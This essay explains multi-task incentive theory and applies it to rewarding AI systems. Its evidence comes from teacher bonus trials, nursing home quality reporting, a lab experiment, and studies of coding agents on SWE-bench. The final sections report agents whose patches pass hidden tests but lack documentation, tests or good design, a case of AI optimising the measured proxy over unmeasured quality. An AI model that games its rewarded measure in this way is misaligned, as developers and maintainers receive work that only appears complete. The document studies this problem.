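Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the result for a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to put all their attention into punctuality. A penalty for punctuality would lead the contractor to put no attention into it and less into the job overall. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why completion bonuses are rare in home remodelling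 and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

The case for a fixed wage depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured work is essential. If the owner valued an hour of either kind of work equally, she would lose nothing when a bonus moved all the hours to the measured kind, and would gain from any hours the bonus added. A fixed wage is right when the tasks compete fully and the measured work cannot replace the unmeasured work.

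### How much neglect the best reward leaves

A constructed example shows what happens when the tasks help each other. Each unit of either task is worth 1 to the school, scores contain no luck, and the teacher's cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² − kt₁t₂.

Here C₁₂ is −k and C₂₂ is 1, so the spillover is k. With k = 0.5 and a reward of b, the teacher chooses t₁ = 1.33b and t₂ = 0.67b.

| Reward per unit of tested work | Basic skills | Thinking skills | Joint surplus |
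|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| First best | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best reward is 1.5, because each unit of test teaching is worth 1 in itself and brings half a unit of thinking skills with it. With a reward of 3, the school gets the full first-best amount of thinking skills, but it also gets twice as much test teaching as it wants, and the teacher's extra effort uses up the whole surplus. So a strong enough reward can end the neglect of the untested quality and still leave everyone worse off.

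Without a spillover (k = 0), the best reward is 1 and the teacher chooses (1, 0), while the first best is (1, 1). The spillover reduces the relative shortfall in thinking skills from 100% to 50%, but the absolute shortfall is one unit either way. The lost surplus is also half a unit either way, which is half of the attainable surplus without the spillover and a quarter with it.

To see why the absolute loss stays put, we can rewrite the teacher's cost as

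½(1 − k²)t₁² + ½(t₂ − kt₁)².

The second bracket contains her dedicated effort, which is teaching thinking skills beyond what test teaching develops. The school wants one unit of this effort, since each unit is worth 1 and its marginal cost reaches 1 after one unit, but the teacher does none. Neither amount depends on k. Under the best reward, she does exactly the first-best amount of test teaching and still no dedicated effort.

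In this example, a positive spillover makes the work as a whole more valuable but does not reduce the shortfall. The shortfall stays exactly the same because the values are constant and the costs are quadratic. In the fixed-budget example, the absolute shortfall did shrink, because more time on checking left less time for redrafting even at the first best. A teacher who can work longer does not face that limit.

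In an example of competition, k = −0.5 and the teacher enjoys the work, so each unit of either task is worth 1.5 to her before the cost of effort. On a fixed salary she chooses (1, 1), for a joint surplus of 3.5 that includes her enjoyment. The best reward is 0.5, which leads to (1.67, 0.67) and a surplus of 3.67. A reward of 1, the full value of the tested work to the school, leads to (2.33, 0.33) and a surplus of 3.5, the same as with no reward for scores.

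### The angle between what is rewarded and what is valued

Baker also measures alignment by the angle between two arrows, the same angle used earlier for the loan assistant. Here, f shows how much each action adds to the principal's value, and g shows how much it adds to measured performance.

As in Gibbons's version of the model, an agent with costs of ½a₁² + ½a₂² who earns b per unit of measured performance chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Write f·g for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and g·g and f·f for the corresponding sums of squares. The surplus is

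b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g).

It is greatest at b = (f·g)/(g·g), where it equals ½(f·g)²/(g·g). At the first best the agent would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, for a surplus of ½(f·f). Dividing one by the other gives the share that the principal and agent keep between them:

(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this squared form from Baker's cosine.

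With a fixed budget, the share kept was cos θ. When effort can change, the share is cos² θ, because each unit of misdirected effort is worth less by a factor of cos θ and the principal therefore wants less of it by the same factor. In the teacher example without a spillover, f is (1, 1) and g is (1, 0), so the angle is 45 degrees and the share kept is one half.

For an agent with risk aversion r, Budde multiplies cos²θ by a second factor, (g·g)/(g·g + rσ²), so a measure that points in exactly the right direction can still be of little use if it is too noisy.

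At k = 0.5 the arrows f and g are unchanged, but the share kept is three quarters. Baker's formula does not allow for tasks that affect each other's cost. Budde's generalisation compares the efforts that result from the reward with the first-best efforts, and measures lengths and angles by the cost of effort. For the teacher, test teaching and the thinking skills it brings along count as one activity and dedicated effort as another, and the two have independent costs. The angle between the rewarded direction and the one the school values is then 30 degrees, so the share kept is cos²30°, or 0.75.

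Budde's own example reverses this. The principal values only one of two complementary tasks, but the measure counts both equally. The index also rises from one half to three quarters. He adds that if the agent is risk-averse enough, this distorted measure can be better than a perfectly aligned one with the same apparent signal-to-noise ratio.

### When to weaken a reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multi-task result to AI with the example of a self-driving car. A developer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but has much less reliable ways to reward it for accommodating other drivers. They suggest that the developer may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the reward for cooperation can have its full effect. They add that she should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward because she cannot reward other important outcomes.

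Weakening the reward suits the car example because speed and courtesy compete. When the qualities help each other, weakening the reward for one also reduces the other. In the teacher example with k = 0.5, cutting the reward from 1.5 to 1 reduces thinking skills from 1 unit to 0.67. Similarly, if an assistant explains loans more coherently when it checks them more carefully, a developer who weakened the reward for accuracy would get less coherent explanations.

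For a weaker reward to change behaviour, something must also compete with it. If correctness is the only thing that affects training, halving its reward can change the speed of learning but not the ranking of possible replies. The teacher's effort falls because the reward has to outweigh the burden of that effort. In AI training, the competing factor can be a penalty for long replies, a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, or a reward for another quality.

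Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs on a social network might receive some reward for the size of the network, advertising revenue or the absence of bad publicity. Offensive tags would worsen all of these outcomes, even if the designer had never anticipated such tags. In Baker's terms, these measures are less distorted than a count of correct tags, but a single tagging system has so little influence on a company's revenue that the reward would be mostly noise.

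### A provider that chooses the model and the token budget

Effort can grow most literally when a customer buys answers from an AI provider. The provider pays for every token, the small piece of text that a model generates at each step, and can buy more whenever that is profitable. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a provider who secretly chooses both the language model and the number of tokens. The customer sees only the quality of the output and pays a share b of its value. Sreenivas and Larson consider this better than the usual price per token, which gives the provider a reason to pad its answers or substitute a cheaper model.

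Quality in their model is accuracy, and x tokens produce

q = M(1 − e^(−hx)).

M is the highest accuracy the language model can reach, and h is the speed at which it gets there. If a token costs c, in the same units as quality, the provider keeps adding tokens until the next one earns only c. This gives

x = (1/h) ln(b/τ), where τ = c/(Mh),

and an accuracy of M(1 − τ/b). The number τ is the smallest share at which the language model is worth running. The customer keeps (1 − b)M(1 − τ/b), which is greatest when b is the square root of τ.

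When a provider can choose between two language models, a small increase in the share the customer offers can make it switch. In a made-up example, a cheap model has a ceiling of 60% and τ = 0.04, and a capable one has a ceiling of 90% and τ = 0.09. If the provider used only the cheap model, the customer would offer a 20% share and get 48% accuracy. Raising the share to just under 41.6% would lift accuracy to 54%. At about 41.6%, the capable model becomes more profitable for the provider, and accuracy jumps to 71%. The customer does best by offering just enough to trigger this switch. She then keeps the equivalent of 41.2 points of accuracy, compared with 38.4 from the cheap model at a 20% share.

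Even this accuracy is below the first best of 82%. To get one more point, the customer has to give up a larger share of all the points she is already getting. The school avoided this problem because it could raise the reward and lower the salary. Under-investment can therefore affect even a perfectly measured quality, and any coherence that comes as its by-product will be lower too.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairings of openly available language models on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one covering many subjects. They then had simple learning algorithms play the customer and the provider, and the algorithms settled close to the predicted contract and response. This supports their account of how the parties would learn to behave when only accuracy matters.

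An unmeasured quality changes the best contract in the way expected from the teacher formula. If each point of accuracy also brought coherence worth half a point to the customer, the best share for the cheap model alone would rise from 20% to about 24%. More tokens from the same model may improve its explanations along with its answers, but a different model writes differently. Switching models to raise accuracy from 54% to 71% could therefore make the explanations clearer or worse, and a contract based on accuracy would reward the provider equally in either case.

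### Agents who care about what the evaluation misses

A principal can also look for an agent that wants to do the unrewarded work. Suppose the teacher values each unit of thinking skills at m, while the school values it at 1. She now does m units of dedicated effort. If the school sets the best reward for test results and we count only the value to the school and the cost of effort, the lost surplus is ½(1 − m)². The loss is 0.5 if she doesn't care about thinking skills, 0.125 if she cares half as much as the school, and zero if she cares equally. At m = 2 she does too much dedicated effort, and the loss is 0.5 again.

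Lowering λ, the alignment gap, raises the agent's concern for every quality at once. At λ = 0.5 the teacher would have half the school's concern for both tasks, and the loss would be 0.125. At λ = 0 she would do everything the school wanted without a bonus. But a teacher who cared fully about thinking skills and not at all about test results would also reach the first best with a reward of 1 for test results, because the reward can make up for her lack of concern for the measured task. Her concern for thinking skills, which aren't measured, can come only from her own preferences.

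In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) explain when an employer should prefer a biased agent. In their model, a manager divides a resource between two activities and privately learns how productive each will be. Linking her pay to performance makes her act on what she knows, but if an activity is poorly measured, it also leads her to chase results that look good and achieve little. The employer therefore rewards the well-measured activity strongly and the other weakly. This draws too much of the resource to the well-measured activity, and a manager biased towards the other activity corrects that.

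If all the shocks in the model are equally variable, the best manager's preferred split differs from the employer's by

(ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3m₁ + m₂),

in the direction of the poorly measured activity. Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between measured and true results in the two activities, while m₁ and m₂ say how costly the manager and the employer find it to depart from their own preferred splits. Suppose the correlations are 0.9 and 0.1 and both costs are 1. A manager who shares the employer's preferences receives rewards of 0.32 and 0.18 on the two activities, and on average puts 13 percentage points too much into the well-measured one. The best manager leans 20 points the other way. She receives 0.35 and 0.15, responds more strongly to what she knows about the well-measured activity, and on average divides the resource exactly as the employer would.

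Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that the bias has no value, and the employer should choose a manager who shares the employer's preferences, if the manager has no useful private information, if the measures are pure noise, or if they reveal output perfectly. The same holds if one measure reveals the split itself. For the loan assistant, that measure would be a reliable record of how much computation went into redrafting.

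Other assumptions can also reverse the link between preferences and pay. Chaigneau and colleagues contrast their version of the theory with a 2016 model by Bénabou and Tirole. In that model, people who care more about the unmeasured task choose weaker rewards for the measured one, because strong rewards would draw them away from the work they value.

None of this makes a lower λ undesirable. In these models, the manager who shares the employer's preferences agrees about the usual split, but she doesn't care about output itself, so she uses her private information only if she is paid to. An agent with λ = 0 in Wang and Huang's model would use that information for the principal's benefit without any reward. The case for bias applies to agents with a general leaning, such as a language model that habitually writes full explanations, and it weakens as the agent cares more about the results themselves.

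Choosing such a leaning is harder with AI than with managers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that human agents come with their own preferences, whereas designers set an AI system's goals. An employer can look at a candidate's career, but a developer who wants an assistant that leans strongly towards coherence has to train it to do so, which requires some way to recognise coherence.

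## Schools, care homes and a laboratory: what happened to unrewarded results

Economists have tested the multi-task models on people by rewarding one result and recording another that they don't reward. If the unrewarded result improves, either work on the rewarded one also helps it or the reward has increased effort overall. If it gets worse, the two kinds of work probably compete.

Both outcomes are changes from what people did without the reward. To find a shortfall from the first best, a researcher also has to know what each result is worth and how much effort it takes to produce. Field studies rarely have that information, so most can show whether unrewarded quality rose or fell but not whether it ended up at the level the principal would want.

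### Two trials of rewards for teachers

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in 300 government-run primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' average improvement in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 schools had no bonuses. Each percentage point of improvement was worth 500 rupees, after a threshold of five points in the first year, and the average bonus was meant to be about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

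The researchers also tested science and social studies in grades 3 to 5, and neither subject counted towards the bonus. In the first year, schools heard about these tests only a week beforehand and knew they were for research.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random. Schools competed on the government's district exams, either on their average score or on how much it had improved. Every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received a prize such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. The charity also gave pupils its own exams, which did not count towards the prizes.

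The table shows results after two years of each scheme, in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Result | Rewarded? | Gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, maths | Yes | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| India, language | Yes | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
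| India, science | No | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| India, social studies | No | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Kenya, government exams | Yes | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Kenya, charity's exams | No | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.11 |

In India the bonus clearly improved results in subjects it did not pay for, and social studies gained about as much as language. In Kenya the best estimate of the effect on unrewarded exams is close to zero.

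### How the Indian gains may have spread

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also examined why science and social studies scores had improved. They predicted each pupil's maths and language scores from earlier results and background, and treated any score above the prediction as additional learning. Pupils with more additional learning, especially in language, also did better in science and social studies. Once the researchers allowed for this additional learning, attending a bonus school made little further difference (−0.05 standard deviations in science and 0.01 in social studies). They conclude that bonus schools did nothing different in the unrewarded subjects, and that better maths and language skills caused the gains there.

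This explanation is plausible, because a child who reads better can follow a science lesson and understand the questions in a science test. A national survey had found that nearly 60% of rural Indian children aged 6 to 14 could not read at the level expected in second grade. But the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains, because the researchers randomly assigned only the bonuses, not the additional learning in language. In these schools, one teacher typically teaches every subject to a grade. If the bonus made that teacher work harder all day, scores in all four subjects would rise together, and the calculation would give much the same result.

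The bonus improved the unrewarded subjects under either explanation, but the two explanations lead to different predictions for other cases. Better reading would help pupils with science in any school where they struggle to read, whereas a general increase in effort depends on the teacher being able to work harder and willing to do so across subjects.

About 30% of the Indian maths and language tests consisted of questions that presented familiar skills in an unfamiliar way, to check whether pupils understood the material or had only drilled it. Bonus schools improved on these questions as much as on textbook-style ones, so drilling alone probably did not produce the gains. However, these questions also counted towards the bonus, which leaves only science and social studies as evidence about unrewarded results.

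### Why the Kenyan exams did not show the same spillover

Kenyan schools had an easier way to win prizes, which was to get more pupils to sit the government exams. A pupil who missed an exam received a mark of 15 in most subjects and zero in English, while the average mark among those who sat the exams was 38. Persuading one more pupil of average ability to attend therefore raised that pupil's contribution by about two standard deviations. The share of pupils taking the exams rose by seven percentage points. The score that determined the prizes improved by 0.22 standard deviations in the second year, and Glewwe and colleagues calculate that the rise in exam-taking accounted for about two-thirds of this. The dropout rate did not change, so the schools had mostly persuaded pupils who were already enrolled. Sitting the exams would not have taught these pupils much that helped them in other tests.

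In India, a pupil who took the first test but missed the later one counted as no improvement in the first year and as a five-point loss in the second. Bonus schools and other schools lost similar shares of pupils between tests. Teachers could not gain much from attendance alone and had more reason to improve what pupils could do.

The remaining third of the Kenyan improvement came from higher marks, and some of that probably reflected exam technique. Headmasters reported more preparation sessions, in which teachers tell pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. Nearly all the government exams were multiple choice. In the first year the charity's exams were too, and the estimated gains on both sets were almost identical, at about 0.05 standard deviations. In the second year the charity switched mainly to fill-in-the-blank questions, and the estimates diverged. Within the charity's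 English exam, pupils at prize schools improved more on the harder multiple-choice questions than on the fill-in-the-blank questions. The sample included only four of those multiple-choice questions, but the finding is consistent with the other results.

The two trials also differ in what "unrewarded" means. The Kenyan prizes depended on all the main school subjects, so the unrewarded measure was not a neglected subject but the charity's exams, which tested English and maths again in a different format. The Kenyan result is therefore about whether a higher score reflects wider knowledge of the same subject, while the Indian result is about whether learning in one subject helps another.

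About a quarter of Indian teachers and a fifth of Kenyan teachers were absent on a typical day. Teachers in both countries could therefore have worked more, so spare effort alone doesn't explain the contrast. Neither scheme improved attendance, and in Kenya homework and classroom methods didn't measurably change either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute the Indian gains to more and better teaching by those who were present, based partly on interviews with teachers. The Kenyan trial gives a reason to treat such interviews with caution, because three-quarters of the teachers interviewed there said they had set more homework, but pupils reported no increase.

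The size of the reward is not an obvious explanation either, because 3% of an annual salary is 36% of a month's pay, within the range of the Kenyan prizes. But fewer than half of the Kenyan schools won anything, and the prizes depended on the whole school's results. In India, by the end of the second year, bonuses for individual teachers had raised the average score in maths and language by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses, though the difference is only borderline significant. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that strong individual rewards may encourage teachers to invest in lasting learning, while weaker collective ones encourage low-effort ways of raising the score.

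The Kenyan evidence is also too imprecise to rule out a spillover. In India, the gain in science was about half the average gain in the rewarded subjects. Half of the Kenyan gain on the government exams would be about 0.07 standard deviations, which is well within the range for the charity's exams. The difference between the Kenyan gains on rewarded and unrewarded exams is not statistically significant either. The two trials are compatible with spillovers of the same size, although the evidence about attendance and exam technique makes a smaller one in Kenya more likely.

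Glewwe and colleagues cite an evaluation of another reward scheme, in Kentucky, where scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test but much less on a separate one. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which bonuses did not raise student achievement, so there was no gain to spill over to unrewarded results.

### An improvement can leave most of the shortfall in place

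The Indian result is strong evidence against the fear that paying for maths and language must damage other subjects. It does not show that teachers gave science as much attention as it deserved. In the earlier example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the best reward for test results raised thinking skills from zero to one unit, while the first best was two. A trial comparing teachers with and without that reward would find a large spillover but could not detect that thinking skills were still one unit below the first best.

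After two years, pupils in the Indian bonus schools answered about 30% of the new maths questions correctly, compared with 26% in schools without bonuses. These low scores do not measure under-investment, because the tests covered a wide range of difficulty and many pupils might miss many questions even with first-best investment.

Some schools in the trial received an extra teacher or a cash grant instead of bonuses. After two years, their pupils had gained 0.09 standard deviations in maths and language, compared with 0.22 in the bonus schools, and the bonuses cost about a quarter less. But neither alternative was designed to ensure that science got enough attention.

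Another group of schools that also earned bonuses for science would have been more informative. If science had improved more there without a comparable loss elsewhere, the original bonus must have missed worthwhile gains. In the worked example, paying for both skills at their full value produces exactly the first-best outcome. Applying this to real schools would still require an estimate of how much the extra effort burdened teachers.

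### Published scores for American nursing homes

Public reporting is closer than a bonus to the evaluation of a commercial AI product, because the reward comes from customers who see a score. In April 2002, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme began publishing selected measures of nursing home quality, first in six states and then nationally. Families could compare homes on a website called Nursing Home Compare.

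One published measure was the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Improving it can take a lot of staff time, because helping a resident dress herself may take longer than dressing her. That time might also improve her general confidence and fitness, or it might leave less time for care that the website did not cover.

Some evidence from the first years seems to favour a positive spillover. Homes that scored well on the published measures also tended to do better on unpublished ones, while low-scoring homes improved less on the unpublished measures or got worse, and their nurse staffing fell by more. But this is a correlation across homes, and a home with a capable manager and enough nurses may simply provide better care of every kind. Correlations across AI models have the same weakness.

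Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, looked instead at changes over time among residents recovering after a hospital stay, using nursing home assessments and Medicare hospital claims from 1999 to 2005. They also used small nursing homes to see what happened to care where there was less to publish, since the website reported on a home only if it had enough assessments. Konetzka (2012) later summarised the evidence on quality, including this study, as showing small and inconsistent improvements.

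Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, reached a more negative conclusion. After public reporting began, care homes improved on the reported dimensions and deteriorated on the unreported ones. She found no evidence that they cut the resources they put into quality, such as staff. This suggests they moved existing effort from one kind of care to another, as the loan assistant does with its fixed budget.

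*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion paper by Lu, explains how she separated the two kinds of quality. Government inspectors check each home on about 190 points and issue a citation for each one that falls below a minimum standard. Lu sorted the points into those that the published measures broadly covered and those they didn't. She then compared how citations in each group changed after publication began in pilot states with how they changed over the same period in states where it had not yet begun. The sample contained 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. Non-profit homes shifted towards the published qualities as much as for-profit homes did, so the lack of a profit motive did not protect the aspects of care that the published measures left out.

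Lu's comparison suits the question better than the correlation across homes. It follows published and unpublished qualities under the same policy, and any general change in a state's nursing homes affects both. It also uses inspectors' findings, whereas the homes themselves supply most of the information behind the website's measures. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* reviews research that found homes substantially under-reported at least some indicators. If a home leaves out a fall or an infection, its published quality may seem to improve when its care has not.

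Inspectors' findings also have weaknesses. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender found that homes bring in more and better-qualified staff around an inspection and admit fewer residents, and that nearly all of these changes end as soon as the inspection does. They conclude that inspection ratings are unlikely to show a home's absolute quality but still help to tell better homes from worse ones. Lu's results could therefore partly reflect a change in what homes prepare for inspectors. Her companion paper also covers only the first months of the policy, when homes may still have been adjusting.

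Researchers disagree about whether publication gave homes much of a reward. Lu found that customers became more sensitive to the published measures. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, found that the policy was generally unrelated to quality or customer demand, although homes with more competitors improved more than homes with fewer. If many families had no real choice of home, a study could find no change in unpublished care simply because the published scores mattered too little to change anyone's work.

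On balance, the evidence supports a shift away from unpublished quality more than a general improvement in it. The shift may have been limited to certain homes or to the policy's early months, and its size is uncertain.

Even a clear fall in unpublished quality would not establish under-investment. Lu notes that nobody knows the value of a little more effort on each dimension. If the published qualities matter most to residents' health, moving effort towards them could improve care overall and bring it closer to the first best. Checking homes against the inspectors' minimum standard wouldn't resolve this, because a home can meet it and still provide less than residents would want. Lu found that homes responded to publication, but we don't know whether they had previously put too much or too little effort into the unpublished qualities.

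### A laboratory where the first best is known

An experimenter who invents the work can set its value and cost, which makes the first best easy to calculate. In *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*, Nuno-Ledesma (2025) did this with two abstract activities and varied how closely the rewarded measure matched the principal's idea of quality. An earlier version, *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020), describes the design in detail.

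In each of 32 rounds, 88 students at an American university chose how much effort to put into activities A and B by entering a number from 0 to 60 for each. Higher numbers used up more of their points, and points increased a student's chance of winning money. A computer played the principal and paid a salary plus a bonus for measured performance. Both activities contributed to measured performance and to quality, but in different proportions, and the students earned nothing for quality.

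For one group, activity B contributed about three times as much as A to quality and about 1.3 times as much to measured performance. The angle between the quality and performance arrows, a measure of distortion from Baker's formula, was 17.1 degrees. For the other group, B contributed about seven times as much as A to quality, but A contributed five times as much as B to measured performance, and the angle was 70.8 degrees. The best bonus was about 5.4 points per unit of performance in the well-aligned group and 1.9 in the badly aligned one. Each student worked 16 rounds under each of the two rates.

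Nuno-Ledesma compares the students' choices with the best response to each contract. The set-up also implies the first best, in which effort follows each activity's contribution to quality. The following percentages, calculated from the angles and the rounded proportions, show how a student would respond perfectly to the bonus. They leave out the slight risk aversion that the experiment built into the payments.

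| Alignment and bonus | Effort on A, share of first best | Effort on B, share of first best | Principal's profit, share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 5.4 (best) | 170% | 81% | 91% |
| Good, 1.9 | 58% | 28% | 52% |
| Bad, 1.9 (best) | 230% | 6% | 11% |
| Bad, 5.4 | 670% | 19% | −28% |

With good alignment, the best bonus still produces about a fifth too little of activity B and too much of activity A, but the principal keeps 91% of the attainable profit. With bad alignment, the best bonus is much weaker, effort on B almost disappears, and the principal keeps about a tenth of the attainable profit.

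The students' behaviour was close to these predictions. Halfway through the rounds with good alignment and the best bonus, a typical student put about 17.9 units into activity A, compared with a predicted 16.4 and a first best of roughly 10. The students also put slightly less than predicted into B. Nuno-Ledesma reports that the principal's profit under the best bonus was close to the prediction in both groups. Better alignment therefore moved the students' effort towards the valuable activity and greatly increased the principal's share of the attainable profit, but it did not bring them to the first best.

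When the bonus rose from 1.9 to 5.4 in the badly aligned group, the students put more effort into both activities and quality improved. But the principal's profit fell, because the salary and bonus had to compensate the students for a lot of extra work on A that added little to quality. Someone who measured only quality would have called the stronger bonus a success.

When Nuno-Ledesma made the reverse change, cutting the well-aligned group's bonus from 5.4 to 1.9, profit fell by less than the theory predicts. The students reduced their effort but still worked harder than the smaller bonus justified, and their net earnings did not fall significantly. A principal who pays too little for a well-aligned measure may therefore lose less than one who pays too much for a badly aligned measure.

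In the experiment, Nuno-Ledesma used a computer as the principal so that fairness and concern for another person would not affect the results. The students had no pupil or resident to care about, and no habit of doing the unrewarded activity well. Teachers and nurses often have such motives, so their shortfall could be smaller than the students' even when the measure is equally distorted.

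## Code that passes its tests: does maintainability follow?

Software is a good place to look for free-riding in AI systems, because a computer can check whether code works, while people and other tools can judge its other qualities separately. A coding agent is a language model that can search a project's files, edit them and run commands. Developers usually compare these agents on SWE-bench and related benchmarks, whose tasks come from real open-source projects.

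Each task starts with an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) and a copy of the project from before anyone resolved the issue. The agent submits a patch (a set of code changes), and the benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, so they check that the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the patch doesn't break what already worked. A patch that passes all the tests counts as a solution. The SWE-bench Lite version contains 300 issues, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes another version with 500 issues from 12 Python projects. The same kind of check can serve as a correctness reward in training.

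On GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer merges it, asks for revisions or rejects it. Maintainers want code that works, but they also want a design they can follow, documentation, reasonable speed, no security holes and a style that fits the rest of the project. The hidden tests cover little of what maintainers want beyond working code.

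The tests are also an imperfect measure of whether the code works. A patch can pass them and still contain a bug they don't cover. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may also reject a different solution that is equally valid. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### Newer models on tasks that older models also solved

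Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) with DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025). They ran all four models on SWE-bench Lite with the same agent software and asked only for a working repair.

Opus 4.6 solved 133 issues and the earlier Sonnet 4 solved 108, while V3.2 solved 133 and the earlier R1 solved 79. The models in each pair solved partly different issues, so comparing all their passing patches would mix differences in code quality with differences between the issues. Sun and colleagues therefore focused on the 71 issues that both Claude models solved and the 56 that both DeepSeek models solved.

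The researchers examined the patches with two static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it. CodeQL flags patterns that its rules associate with security weaknesses, unreliability or poor maintainability, and the researchers counted the findings each patch added minus those it removed. CodeScene scores the structure of each file, with lower scores for problems such as excessive length or complicated functions. They also ran each issue's tests five times and recorded processor time and peak memory.

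| Later model compared with earlier model | Claude, 71 issues | DeepSeek, 56 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues with any difference in CodeQL findings | 5 | 4 |
| Issues with any difference in CodeScene score | 10 | 11 |
| Median difference in processor time | +0.048 seconds | −0.020 seconds |
| Median difference in peak memory | +4.5 MiB (2.0%) | +0.5 MiB (0.2%) |

None of the differences in the static-analysis results were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The later models used slightly more memory, but the differences were about the size of the variation between runs.

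These results are weak evidence that quality did not change. Only five Claude pairs differed in CodeQL findings, and even if all five had favoured the same model, the p-value would have been at least about 0.06. CodeScene had a better chance of detecting a difference because ten Claude pairs differed in their scores. Those pairs tended to favour the later model, with an effect size of 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the DeepSeek pairs were evenly balanced. These figures are compatible with a modest improvement in Claude's code.

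There was also little to improve. Depending on the model and the tool, 72% to 94% of all passing patches left the tool's assessment unchanged. On the shared issues, the median Opus 4.6 patch changed three lines, which leaves few choices about design. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of large restructuring tasks, similarly notes that 86% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified modify only one file.

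Sun and colleagues ran the same tools on the human developers' patches. CodeQL classified 50.5% of these as making the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% for the models. CodeScene classified 19.6% of the human patches as making the code worse, within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%. The projects had accepted all the human patches, so CodeQL's count is probably a poor guide to what maintainers care about. Part of the CodeQL gap may be due to size, since larger patches from DeepSeek V3.2 tended to add more CodeQL findings and the human patches may have been larger than the models'.

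The budget could also have affected the results. Each attempt could cost at most $0.50, and the median costs on the public leaderboard were already $0.31 for Opus 4.6 and $0.36 for V3.2. An agent close to its limit has little budget left to tidy its code after it finds a fix.

A more basic problem is that both patches in every pair pass the tests, so the comparison holds measured quality constant. If good design came entirely from getting the code right, two correct patches would tend to be equally well designed and the tools would find no difference. They would also find no difference if the later model's developers had improved correctness and ignored design. The issues that only the later model solved, 62 for Opus 4.6 and 77 for V3.2, would be more informative, and Sun and colleagues recommend studying them next.

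The study also cannot establish how training on tests affects code, because the models it compares differ in other ways. Sonnet and Opus are different tiers of Claude, and R1 and V3.2 differ in design and in how they reason. To isolate the effect of rewarding code for passing tests, a developer would have to train copies of one model with and without that reward.

### What human reviewers reject

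For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of Claude's patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

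| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core function, the two columns are similar. METR suggests that these problems were not strongly correlated with success on the tests, but the sample is too small to say much about this. Only four patches passed, so 50% means two of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. METR also estimated that the passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole task. This is a rough measure of the dedicated effort the agent left out.

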